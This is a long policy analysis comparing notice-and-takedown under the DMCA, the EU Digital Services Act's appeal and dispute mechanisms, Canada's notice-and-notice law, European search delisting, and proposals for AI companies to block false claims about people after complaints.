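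More recent figures are patchy because section 512 doesn't require services to publish the notices they receive or what it costs to handle them. Lumen says its archive grows by more than 40,000 notices a week, including privacy complaints and court orders as well as copyright notices.

Small hosts worried less about the notices they had than about the ones that might come. Several didn't know why the automated senders had left them alone, and one said it had "flown under the radar". They also feared that Congress or the courts would come to expect filters from everyone because YouTube and a few other big companies had them. Engine (2020), which lobbies for startups, told Congress that even minor changes to section 512 could hit small companies hard. (European law has since exempted small firms from some of its own rules.)

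The law professor Rebecca Tushnet told the Senate about the Organization for Transformative Works, a nonprofit that runs a fan fiction archive and had no paid employees and a budget of under $400,000 a year. It hosted more than four million works and got less than one DMCA notice a month. Volunteer lawyers reviewed each notice, and most were invalid. The archive's workload under notice and takedown depends on the number of complaints, but if it had to filter, its workload would depend on the number of uploads. A small company that put a filter on its chatbot would be in the same position.

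Urban and colleagues also argue that expensive measures favor large companies that can already afford them. Hosts have an interest in describing compliance as ruinous, but their testimony isn't needed to show that reading a million notices takes far more work than reading ten.

### What the safe harbor was worth

The hosts that complained about these costs still wanted to keep section 512. They told Urban and colleagues that services "live or die" by its safe harbor, and one called it a "godsend".

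For most of the DMCA's history, a small host could hardly have done without the safe harbor. If a small host got 100 valid-looking notices a year, and without the safe harbor each had a 1% chance of ending in a $30,000 judgment even if the host removed the file, it would expect to lose $30,000 a year and have a 63% chance of losing at least one case. With the safe harbor, it would spend about $500 a year reading notices. *Cox v. Sony* has since reduced the risk of liability for what users do, so the protection may be worth less now.

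The R Street Institute (2024), a US think tank, sees notice and takedown as censorship by threat, because hosts remove lawful speech to avoid an expensive suit. But the threat comes from copyright law's damages, and section 512 gives hosts a way to avoid them. Repealing it would leave hosts with the same liability but without that protection, and many would presumably remove more or stop accepting uploads. Urban and colleagues propose reducing the damages, which would weaken the incentive to remove lawful material while keeping hosts protected.

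The speech that takedowns suppress has to be weighed against the speech that exists only because somebody could afford to host it. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, says there is "no easy metric" for comparing them. That seems right, so even a good estimate of the chilling effect wouldn't settle whether section 512 was good for speech overall.

Hosts also have to claim the safe harbor's protection. Cotropia and Gibson found that many US colleges had failed to do so, and that many of those that had claimed it were confused about important parts of the safe harbor.

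Even a host that complies with the DMCA may have to prove it in court. Universal Music sued Veoh, a video site, arguing among other things that Veoh should have used its filtering technology to stop removed videos from coming back. A federal court in California ruled for Veoh in 2009. The Ninth Circuit agreed, holding that the safe harbor doesn't require a host to police its service in that way, and issued its final opinion in 2013. Veoh had filed for bankruptcy in 2010 and didn't survive long enough to benefit from winning. The lawsuit may not have been the only cause, since competing with YouTube was already hard.

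## The Digital Services Act: reasons, appeals and sanctions for misuse

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) keeps notice and takedown but adds protections for the people whose material a host removes. It covers every kind of illegal content, including defamation and counterfeit goods, whereas section 512 covers only copyright. A host that learns of something illegal and leaves it up can still be liable, so it has a reason to remove first. The Act tries to offset this incentive by making removals easier to contest and by penalizing people who keep sending bad notices.

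### One complaint under the Act

Suppose a customer writes in a review on a large platform that a builder in Lyon left her house with dangerous wiring, and he considers the review defamatory. Under Article 16 he can send the platform a notice with the review's exact web address, his name and email address, a statement that he believes in good faith that the notice is accurate, and an explanation of why the review is illegal. A DMCA notice needs no such explanation, so software can easily send thousands of weak notices.

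A weak notice also puts less pressure on the host. A notice proves that the platform knew about illegal content only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the builder writes only that the review is false, the platform cannot tell whether he is right. Leaving the review up is then less risky than it would be after a well-documented complaint, so *p* in the host's formula is lower.

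If the platform does remove the review, Article 17 requires it to send the customer a statement of reasons. This must give the facts and the law or house rule behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to contest it. Under section 512 a host has to tell the uploader about a removal but not explain it. (A search engine that delists a stranger's page may still fall outside the duty, because Article 17 applies to hosts and only to users whose contact details they have.)

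Article 20 gives the customer at least six months to appeal to the platform for free, and the platform can't leave the decision to software alone. She doesn't have to swear to anything, accept a court's jurisdiction or give the builder her address, the burdens that deter people from filing DMCA counter-notices. The builder can use the same procedure if the platform rejects his notice.

Under Article 21, the person who posted the content or the person who reported it can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body charges users little or nothing, and the platform has to pay the fees if the user wins, but its decisions don't bind either side. Under the DMCA, a removal gets independent review only if someone sues.

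Two more articles concern the senders of notices. Under Article 22, regulators can accredit expert organizations as "trusted flaggers", whose notices platforms must handle first, and can withdraw the status if those notices are often inaccurate. The DMCA has no official way of telling careful senders from careless ones. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. Under Section 512(f) of the DMCA, victims must instead sue and prove that the sender knew the claim was false. Article 23 would have allowed a platform to stop processing Ella Miller's notices without a lawsuit, long before she had sent a million requests.

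Article 19 exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets from Articles 20 to 23. They still have to accept notices and give reasons. The exemption addresses the fear among small American hosts that lawmakers would hold them to YouTube's standards.

### Illegal content and house rules

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission, which held about 2.25 billion of them for the six months to mid-June 2026, or roughly 12 million a day. Very few concern the kind of complaint the builder made. According to the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions.

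By contrast, Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the same six months, counts about 1.69 million Article 16 notices alleging illegal content, not including web search. Google took about 1.36 million actions in response, 98% of them because it judged the content illegal.

More than half of these notices alleged defamation on Google Maps, presumably in reviews of businesses. Google received 935,387 Maps notices of all kinds and took 934,193 actions on them. One notice can lead to several actions, so the figures don't give an approval rate, but they suggest that Google granted a large share. Software handled two-thirds of the Maps notices without human involvement. Software probably can't determine whether a builder's wiring was dangerous, so the incentive to remove content before checking the complaint seems to remain under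 the Act, at least for Google Maps.

The distinction between illegal content and terms-of-service violations is less clear than the 99% figure implies. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers, who are allowed to report only illegal content. One said that when notices cited specific laws, platforms had replied that the material didn't violate their terms of service. Another had sent dozens of reports and thought that fewer than ten appeared in the database. Some removals for illegality are probably recorded in it under another label.

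### Appeals to the platform

Users have appealed 165 million decisions since the Act took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million appeals they resolved. Google Search reported another 17.8 million appeals without giving the outcomes.

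Those 63 million appeals would be about 3 for every 100 statements of reasons, if the volume of statements was similar in the first half of 2026. Counter-notices often number fewer than 1 for every 100 removals. The comparison is rough because many of the European appeals concern advertisements and product listings, but it fits the French survey in which people readily contested blocked uploads when they had a simple way to do so.

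The reversal rate covers only decisions that users appealed, so it isn't an error rate for all decisions. The retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of appealed decisions, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. Sellers with a good case are more likely to appeal, and Maynard suggests that many of the marketplace appeals concern products that are approved on a second review. The totals also combine removals after an Article 16 notice with the far more numerous removals under platforms' own rules. They show that platforms make millions of mistakes that a second review can fix, but not how many of those mistakes began with a bad notice.

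To appeal, users also need to know what to argue against. The German civil rights group GFF has filed a complaint alleging that YouTube's explanations are often too vague for users to tell which rule they broke. People who send notices have a similar problem. The Act requires platforms to tell them promptly what was decided and how to challenge it, but KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* found that auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the reports reviewed, the worst result for any part of the Act.

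### A laboratory test of outside review

Article 21 resembles a 2016 proposal by the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who wanted an outside body to make platforms pay for each wrongful removal. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, tested the idea on 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands.

The students played in pairs, one as a platform and one as a creator, though the instructions didn't use those words. Each player started a round with 10 tokens. The platform had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Answering yes stood for taking down the creator's material, and answering no for keeping it up. Half the mazes had a solution, so takedown was the right answer for half of them.

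A takedown cost the creator 4 tokens and the platform nothing. Each time the platform wrongly kept something up, its chance of losing everything it had earned over five rounds rose by 10 percentage points. The creator, who had twice as long to study the maze, could spend 2 tokens to object. But the computer forwarded only a quarter of the objections, to imitate how little attention real platforms give them.

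Half the students then played a version with an outside body that always knew the right answer. A creator whose objection had failed could pay the body 5 tokens to review the decision. If she won, she got her material back and received 8 tokens from the platform. If she lost, she forfeited the fee.

A creator who accepts a takedown ends the round with 6 tokens. If she takes her complaint as far as the outside body, she ends with 11 tokens if she wins and −1 if she loses. Complaining is therefore worthwhile on average only if she is more than about 58% sure she is right, which discourages frivolous cases.

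The outside body also changes the platform's incentives. If the platform has no idea which decision is right, keeping the material costs it about 2.5 tokens on average (a one-in-two chance of a mistake, times 10% of up to 50 tokens). Removal used to be free but now costs an average of 4 tokens if every wronged creator complains, which makes keeping the material cheaper.

| Last 15 rounds | Without outside body | With outside body |
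|---|---|---|
| Wrongful takedowns, as a share of first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Material wrongly kept up, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators challenged | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Wrongful takedowns in platforms' first decisions, before any complaint, fell by more than a third. But platforms also kept up more material they should have removed, and the overall fall in first-decision errors was too small to rule out chance. Platforms became more accurate only on the easy mazes, where their first answers went from 61% correct to 74%. On the hard mazes, they mostly replaced wrongful takedowns with failures to remove material.

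The better final outcomes came largely from creators who used the outside body. They took 90 of their 97 opportunities and won 58 times. Since Fiala and Husovec programmed the body never to be wrong, more complaints were bound to produce more correct outcomes. The improvement also looks weaker when the students who got the outside body are compared with their own earlier rounds. They had reached 70% without it, and their rise to 75% wasn't statistically significant. Fiala and Husovec think this comparison understates the effect, because platform players made more mistakes as they learned that takedowns were safe.

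The experiment is good evidence that people contest more removals when they expect someone to listen, and that charging for wrongful removals reduces them. It doesn't show how large either effect would be on a real platform, because real dispute bodies make mistakes and few platforms receive notices of which exactly half are wrong. Fiala and Husovec also list other reasons people don't complain, such as fear of retaliation or material that isn't worth the trouble, which their game doesn't test.

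The final law also gives users a weaker remedy than the game did. The Commission's original proposal would have let the outside bodies issue binding decisions, but Article 21 doesn't. A user who wins can recover her expenses but gets no reward comparable to the game's 3 extra tokens.

### What the dispute bodies have done

Regulators had certified nine dispute settlement bodies in eight countries by the time Eder, Russo and colleagues reviewed the bodies' reports for 2025 in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. One of the busiest is Appeals Centre Europe, founded with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. It checks whether platforms followed their own policies and doesn't take complaints about copyright or about whether content is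 illegal, so the builder and his customer would have to find another body.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about half of them eligible. The Centre made about 10,300 decisions but saw the content in fewer than 3,000 of the cases. In the rest, the platform didn't supply it, so the Centre decided in the user's favour by default.

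| Complaint | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removed content | Almost 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| The platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. In more than 1,300 of those cases it thought the platform should have removed something, and in about 300 it thought the platform should have left something up. Much of what it wanted removed was hate speech, and it may well have been right. But it favored removal far more often than leaving content up, so outside bodies may reduce over-removal less than some people hope.

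The default decisions also inflate the reported share of rulings against platforms. Maynard reports that outside bodies ruled against the largest platforms in 85.5% of disputes in the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe's figure would be 88% if it counted its defaults, so much of the 85.5% probably reflects missing files rather than bad moderation.

Platforms often ignore the decisions. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't get consistent data on whether they comply, but User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, does. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%, according to Eder and colleagues, who all work for either User Rights or a company that sells moderation software and so have an interest in the system's success. But Google itself reports that it implemented none of the 65 full reversals that outside bodies issued in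 the first half of 2025. This may make its record look worse than it was, because Google reviews each case before the verdict, and some of the cases it settled at that stage may be among the 169 that ended without one.

Some platforms have also been slow to take part in the reviews. According to SpaceDaily, YouTube had sent Appeals Centre Europe no content by August 2025, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. YouTube has since sent some content. In some disputes over suspended accounts, platforms say they can't find the post that led to the suspension. Regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are negotiating common standards for sharing content.

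Platforms can also object to paying for the procedure. Eder and colleagues reply that outside decisions work as quality control and that a platform can reduce its fees by making fewer mistakes. A platform that ignores the decisions gets neither benefit.

At present the fees are too small to have much effect either way. Maynard counts 14,989 outside disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 appeals that platforms decided themselves. If each dispute cost €100 (an invented figure), the expected cost would be about 3 cents per appealed decision, and far less per removal. Three cents wouldn't change the decision of a host weighing a $5 file against a 1% chance of a $30,000 judgment. In the experiment, by contrast, a platform that lost a dispute paid most of what it could earn in a round.

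### Suspending people who send bad notices

Google suspended 67 people in the first half of 2025 for repeatedly sending manifestly unfounded legal notices, which is one suspension for every 25,000 notices it received. It warns them first and then closes their requests unread for up to six months. Maynard found 438 such suspensions across all the largest platforms in the second half of the year.

Maynard concludes that platforms punish junk appeals much more than junk reports, counting 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded appeals, of which YouTube reported 1.5 million. YouTube's total may consist mostly of blocked appeals about advertisements. Google's previous report listed 114,362 of those, but said that YouTube didn't restrict users' appeals at all. Without YouTube, the ratio of suspensions for appeals to suspensions for reports is still more than 300 to 1.

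A few hundred suspensions could still prevent a lot of misuse if they stop people as prolific as Ella Miller. But the reports don't give the number of notices the suspended people had sent.

Some senders are obvious candidates for suspension. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes Enforcity, a company that sent AI-generated DMCA notices about content that didn't exist on Automattic's services. Automattic processed 838 of them in the second half of 2025 and had repeatedly told Enforcity that it didn't host the material. It suspects that Enforcity's clients pay by the notice. A six-month suspension would hurt a business like that. It would do less to whoever attacked Press Gazette, who invented a company name for one notice and could invent another for the next. And an agent whose notices are wrong 4% of the time probably wouldn't count as sending manifestly unfounded notices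 "frequently", even if its errors run into the millions.

### The influence of trusted flaggers

Some legal scholars worry that platforms will remove whatever a trusted flagger reports. Sekwenz and colleagues summarize the objections, including the risk of "censorship-by-proxy" when the flagger is a public authority that can get speech removed without going to court. Ireland's first trusted flagger was a public authority, its central bank, which reports financial scams, according to Hayes Solicitors' *Digital Services Act Enters Enforcement Phase and New Compliance Pressures Emerge*.

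The French organization Point de Contact sent 29,640 notices in 2025, and platforms removed 97% of the reported material, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025*. Like Google's similar rate for DMCA requests, this figure alone doesn't show that the notices were accurate. But accuracy is more plausible here because much of the organization's work concerns child protection, where illegality is often obvious. The same removal rate would be more worrying for political speech.

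So far, many trusted flaggers seem to have too little influence. They sent 28 of the 1.69 million notices in Google's report. Those who spoke to Sekwenz and colleagues described platforms that accept only 10 or 20 web addresses at a time, ask repeatedly for the same information and then stop replying. Trusted flaggers get no public money for the work, and one organization spent more than 200 hours on its application. As a result, priority handling will probably go to the industries and causes that have money. One flagger that reports intellectual property violations told the researchers that its success rate was very high.

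### What small firms are spared

The exemption in Article 19 would suit a volunteer-run host like the Organization for Transformative Works. It would still have to explain each removal to the uploader, which is little work for a host with so few notices, but it wouldn't need a formal appeals system or have to pay a dispute body. Its users would lose the corresponding rights and depend on the volunteers' goodwill to correct a wrongful removal. People who report illegal content can also be worse off. One trusted flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that some smaller sites are outside the flagging system and that even finding their contact details can be hard.

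The threshold depends on staff and finances rather than number of users. A company with 40 employees, €8 million in turnover and 20 million European users is exempt. It loses the exemption if it reaches 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates it as a very large platform.

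## Forwarded notices, public archives and delisting by name

Under the DMCA and the Digital Services Act, a host that gets a convincing complaint is supposed to take the material down. Canadian copyright law instead requires the internet provider to forward the complaint to its customer, without requiring it to remove anything. This system, known as notice and notice, began as a voluntary arrangement between internet providers and copyright owners and became law in 2015.

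### One notice in Canada

Suppose a film company sees someone sharing its film from a Canadian internet address. The company doesn't know who the person is, but it can tell from the address which provider to write to. Under section 41.25 of the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (2018), its notice must identify the company, the film and the company's rights in the film. The notice must also give the internet address and the date and time of the alleged infringement.

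Section 41.26 of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), in its current text, requires the provider to forward the notice as soon as feasible, tell the company that it has done so, and keep records that could identify the customer. It must keep those records for six months, or a year if the company sues. The provider can't charge for any of this, and if it fails to comply, the company can claim between C$5,000 and C$10,000 from it. The customer doesn't have to do anything. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's guide, *Notices to Canadian Internet subscribers*, explains that a notice doesn't prove infringement and that only a court can decide whether infringement occurred.

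In the host's formula, *D* was the damages a host could owe for leaving a file up. A Canadian provider instead owes damages for failing to forward a notice, so it has no reason to remove lawful material. It also has no reason to check the notice, since an automated email costs almost nothing and withholding a valid notice costs at least C$5,000. Mistaken notices therefore reach customers, who get a worrying email but keep their files.

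Parliament chose notice and notice deliberately. In *Rogers Communications Inc. v. Voltage Pictures, LLC* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada acknowledged that takedown is "obviously a preferable scheme" for copyright owners. But it cited criticism that takedown undermines the presumption of innocence and unnecessarily limits free expression, and it described notice and notice as an attempt to balance the two sides.

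### Settlement demands

Within days, Geist (2015), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, published a notice that the American company Rightscorp had sent on behalf of the music company BMG. The notice warned of liability of up to $150,000 per infringement, although Canadian law caps damages for non-commercial infringement at C$5,000. Reuters' *Stop threats to Canada's online pirates, rights holders told* (2015) reports that a government spokesman called such notices misleading and said companies couldn't use them to demand money.

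But nothing in the law stopped them. Geist (2015) reports in *Misuse of Canada's Copyright Notice System Continues* that the government had considered regulations that might have included a fee for senders, then launched the system without fees, limits on content or penalties for false statements. By late February another American company, CEG TEK, was sending thousands of notices that offered to settle, apparently for US$150 each. CEG TEK would learn who a recipient was only if that person settled. If one recipient in a hundred paid (an invented rate), 10,000 notices would bring in US$15,000, and the providers would pay for delivery.

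Providers had to deliver the demands, but some added a warning. TekSavvy, a smaller provider, tells customers in its cover note, *Notice-and-Notice Wrapper* (2020), that it can't verify a notice's accuracy or its sender.

In December 2018 Parliament barred notices from containing settlement offers, demands for payment or personal information, or links to any of these. A notice that breaks the rule is invalid, and the provider doesn't have to forward it. But someone has to identify the invalid notices, and CTV News' *Copyright notices can no longer demand payment for alleged piracy* puts the number of notices in the millions. A provider that rejects a valid notice by mistake may owe at least C$5,000. Three months after the change, TorrentFreak's *Canada's New Anti-Abuse Copyright Notice Rules Are Being Ignored* (2019) reported that the demands hadn't stopped.

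Providers told a parliamentary review that notices were expensive to process because they had no standard format. The review recommended that the government require a machine-readable one, according to TorrentFreak's *Canadian Copyright Review Rejects Site-Blocking Regime, Keeps Safe Harbors*. That seems like the better fix, because a form with fixed fields leaves no room for a demand for money. An AI company designing its own request form could use fixed fields from the start.

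### Who pays to identify a customer

Forwarding a notice doesn't tell the copyright owner who received it. An owner who wants to sue needs a court order, called a Norwich order, that makes the provider name the customer. Voltage Pictures and several other film companies sought one to identify a customer of Rogers, a large provider. They planned to eventually sue about 55,000 people, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018). They argued that Rogers already had to keep the records for free, so it should hand over the name for free, but Rogers wanted to charge C$100 an hour.

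The Supreme Court held that a provider must pay to match the internet address to an account and to check the match, since the statute already requires both. The provider can charge the reasonable cost of using those records to find the customer's name and address. The case then went back to the trial court, the Federal Court of Canada, which awarded Rogers C$67.23 plus tax in *Voltage Pictures, LLC v. Salna* (2019) for just under two hours' work at C$35 an hour. The film companies paid no provider fees to send the notices, but identifying all 55,000 customers at that rate would cost them about C$3.7 million before they could sue everyone.

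In Canada, accusing someone costs almost nothing, but identifying the accused costs money and requires a judge's approval. A DMCA counter-notice gives the complainant the uploader's name and address without either. In October 2025 a judge refused to make three providers name customers accused of sharing the film *Hellboy: The Crooked Man*, because the production company's evidence was too weak. The company returned with better evidence, and in the Federal Court of Canada's *Hellboy Productions, Inc. v. Doe #1* (2026) a second judge ordered one of the providers, Cogeco, to identify its customers. The suit has more than 2,400 unnamed defendants.

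The company only had to show a plausible claim, which is easy for anyone with a real film and a log of internet addresses. It would be harder for someone like the sender of the second notice against Press Gazette, who had invented both the company and the copyright.

### Whether people stop after a warning

Most of the evidence on repeat infringement predates the law. In 2011 a Rogers representative told a Canadian House of Commons committee that about 5% of the company's roughly 1.5 million internet customers had received a notice under the voluntary system. About a third of those customers got a second notice, and a third of that group got another. Geist (2011) concludes in *Rogers Provides New Evidence on Effectiveness of Notice-and-Notice System* that 67% of recipients stopped after one notice and 89% after two. He also cites a games industry figure that 71% of recipients didn't put the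 infringing file back on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

These numbers count notices, and a person who never gets a second one may have switched to another provider, learned to hide, or not been caught again. There was also no comparison group of file sharers who received no warning. Rogers's figures are hard to reconcile, too. It said about 70,000 customers had received a notice. If the number of customers fell by two-thirds with each further notice, they would have received about 105,000 notices, but Rogers processed 207,000 in 2010. Either a small group of households received very many notices, or Rogers was counting different things.

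The other providers couldn't help much. TELUS kept no record of repeat notices, and Bell received more than a million notices in a year and couldn't process them all. Some people probably stop when they learn that someone is watching, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Forwarding also requires someone to forward the notice to. It could work for a site that hosts other people's models. But a chatbot's developer has no uploader to warn, and the complaint has already reached the only party that can change the output.

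### What Lumen publishes

Canadian customers see the complaints against them, and Lumen, the archive that Urban and colleagues used, lets outsiders see complaints too. Wendy Seltzer founded it in the early 2000s under the name Chilling Effects. It holds copyright and trademark notices, defamation and privacy complaints, and court orders. Companies contribute voluntarily, so it doesn't cover those that don't take part.

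Publishing notices helps people find patterns that a company can miss when it judges each notice separately. In 2022 Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, linked nearly 34,000 notices that used backdated copies of articles to get the originals removed from Google's results.

Copyright owners object that notices list where pirated copies are, so people can use an archive of notices to find them. The Copyright Alliance, which represents these owners, told Congress in 2014 that the activities of the archive now called Lumen were "repugnant" to the purposes of section 512. Lumen now hides full web addresses from casual visitors, who have to request them by email, and gives researchers wider access. This addresses much of the objection and preserves most of the archive's research value.

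The problem is worse for privacy complaints, since publishing a request to hide an old bankruptcy announces the bankruptcy again. In 2022 Spain's data protection authority fined Google €10 million, in part for sending removal requests to Lumen that identified the people who had made them. A public log of requests to AI developers would have the same problem, because publishing "stop saying I went to prison" repeats the accusation. But the log could replace each requester's name with a code and still show the type of complaint, the outcome, and whether one sender had made thousands of requests.

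### Delisting by name

The main European rule on hiding personal information from search also comes from a Spanish case. In 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, the notices still appeared in Google searches for his name. The Spanish authority let the newspaper keep the notices, which it had published lawfully, but ordered Google to remove the links. In *Google Spain* (2014) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a search engine can be required to remove such links even when the source is lawful. It reasoned that a search on someone's name assembles a profile of that person, and that the search engine is responsible for doing so, separately from the newspaper's responsibility for publishing.

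A person who wants a result delisted sends the search engine the web address and the reasons. The search engine weighs the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information, which is stronger if the person has a role in public life. If it agrees, it drops the result only for searches on that person's name. The page stays online and still appears in other searches. If it refuses, the person can go to a data protection authority or a court.

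Delisting by name is the closest online parallel to changing a model's answers. When Google delists a page, it changes what its own service shows for a kind of query, as a developer does when it stops a chatbot from repeating a claim about a named person. In both cases the underlying articles stay where they are, so a mistake makes information harder to find without destroying it. The name also roughly indicates how wide a class of outputs the request covers.

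The parallel is weaker in one respect, because a search engine can drop one web address and leave the other results alone, while a model can reword a claim indefinitely or produce it in reply to a question that doesn't mention the person's name. A developer that blocked every answer about the person would remove far more than Google does and would affect other people with the same name.

Google refuses a large share of these requests. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019), by Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, most of them at Google, reports requests to delist 3.2 million web addresses between 2014 and 2019. Google delisted about 45% of them. Requests have since covered more than five million addresses in total. By contrast, Google reported a removal rate of 97.5% for copyright requests.

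The refusals show that a company can turn down requests about hundreds of thousands of web addresses a year when the law lets it weigh the public interest, although they don't prove that Google decides well. A mistaken refusal is also less risky for Google than a copyright suit with statutory damages, because the authority can simply order it to delist the page. Here too, some requesters filed repeatedly, and just 1,000 of them accounted for 16% of the requests.

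### Who has to prove that a claim is false

Weighing privacy against the public interest is harder when the two sides disagree about the facts. In *TU and RE v. Google* (2022), two managers of investment companies said that articles criticizing their business were false and asked Google to delist them. They also accused the site that published the articles of blackmailing companies with bad coverage. Google replied that it couldn't tell whether the articles were accurate.

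The Court of Justice required the requester to show that the information, or a part of it that isn't minor, is manifestly inaccurate. The requester needs to supply only evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and doesn't have to win a case against the publisher first. The search engine doesn't have to investigate. It must delist the page if the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious, and may refuse otherwise. If the search engine learns that a court or regulator is already examining the claim, it must add a warning to the search result. When the case returned to Germany in 2023, the managers failed to get the articles delisted but got thumbnail photographs of themselves removed from the results.

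This test is much stricter than the DMCA's, which requires only a sincere belief from the sender, and a person with no evidence can't meet it by filling in a form. It also shuts out some people who are telling the truth. Someone falsely accused of having a criminal conviction may be able to get an official certificate, but someone falsely accused of bullying a colleague probably has no such proof to send.

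The test suits models fairly well, with one change. If a chatbot made up the accusation, the developer has no article whose public value it must protect. A developer that can't find any source for a damaging claim could reasonably stop the model from making it without asking the person accused to prove it false.

### Telling the publisher

Google has often told publishers when it delists their pages, and European regulators have objected to this practice. In July 2014 it notified the BBC that it had delisted a 2007 post by the journalist Robert Peston about Stan O'Neal, a former head of the bank Merrill Lynch. Peston complained publicly, and many readers assumed that O'Neal had made the request, but it seems to have come from someone who had commented on the post. The post still appeared in searches for O'Neal.

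Notifying publishers let a journalist challenge a removal, but it also led people to suspect the wrong man. Later that year, Europe's data protection authorities advised against notifying publishers routinely. Sweden's authority fined Google about €7 million in 2020, partly over these notices, which it thought would discourage people from using their rights. A court later reduced the fine.

A publisher that isn't told about a delisting request can't point out that the requester is a politician or that the story is true. A search engine could contact the publisher before deciding, but only in doubtful cases and without naming the requester. The publisher might still guess who had asked, but fewer requesters would face that risk. An AI developer could do the same when a model's claim comes from an identifiable article. Often there is no such article, because the model has blended many sources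 or invented the claim.

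## Proposals to make AI companies answer notices about model output

Hosts and search engines answer complaints because the law sets consequences for ignoring them. Chatbots have no equivalent of section 512, so legal scholars have asked whether existing law requires developers to respond and, if not, how a new rule should work. Most of their proposals concern copied works or false claims about people.

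### Blocking a false claim after a complaint

A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A developer rarely knows in advance that its chatbot will invent a crime for a particular person. Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models*, argues that a court might find actual malice if a company learns of a specific invented claim through a complaint and refuses to act. Companies would therefore need a system that Volokh calls "notice-and-blocking".

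The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a draft excerpt from a longer article, uses the example of a man, R.R. A chatbot attributed invented quotes about him to real publications and reported a federal prosecution that never happened. R.R. tells the company that the quotes don't exist and that no court has a record of the case. An employee can check both points with a few searches. The company then adds the chatbot's claims to a table of forbidden assertions, and an output filter checks each answer against the table.

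Volokh compares a company that does nothing after receiving a notice to a newspaper that ignores evidence against its own story. In a 1989 case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could find actual malice partly because nobody at a newspaper had listened to tapes that might have disproved an accusation. A company that takes reasonable steps to block the false claim would be safe from liability for knowing defamation, even if a reworded version sometimes gets through. But Volokh doesn't think the company should have to investigate when a chatbot accurately repeats a credible source's allegation and the subject says the source is wrong.

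This gives companies a better reason to read complaints than section 512 does. A host that reviews a notice and wrongly decides the material is lawful can still owe damages. A chatbot company that checks a public figure's complaint and sincerely concludes that the chatbot's statement is true hasn't acted with actual malice, even if it is mistaken. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence, so a careless check wouldn't protect the company from them. But companies would still spend less by blocking the disputed output without checking the complaint.

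Volokh accepts that the filter would block some harmless mentions of the person and miss some versions of the lie. How much these errors matter depends on how often the model repeats the lie. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about R.R., and the filter blocks 90% of the answers that contain the lie and 5% of those that don't. If 100 answers contain the lie, the filter blocks 90 of them and 495 harmless ones. If 6,000 contain it, the filter blocks 5,400 of them and 200 harmless ones. A developer should therefore measure how often the lie appears before installing a filter.

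Volokh is more worried about lawsuits over negligent design, which wouldn't require a prior complaint. In the Volokh Conspiracy post *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he predicts that companies would respond by limiting output that names real people, so users would lose accurate information as well. ChatGPT has already refused to produce certain names. Volokh adds that a company like OpenAI can pay for lawyers and libel insurance, but these costs might keep a new competitor out of the market.

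In *Defamation by Hallucination*, a review of the article for the online journal Jotwell, Goldberg (2023) finds most of it persuasive but expects fewer claims to succeed. A job applicant has a strong case if she can prove that an employer rejected her because a chatbot invented a criminal conviction. But someone who hears from a friend that a chatbot will produce the false claim may never learn who else has seen it, and would struggle to prove any harm. Goldberg also thinks Congress might protect AI companies, as it did internet services in 1996, when section 230 shielded them from liability for what other people post. He therefore thinks it is more reasonable to fear too little liability than too much.

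If Goldberg is right, libel law puts much less pressure on a company than copyright law does, with its statutory damages. The company then has less reason to block accurate answers, but also less reason to help people with good complaints.

### What the defamation suits have tested

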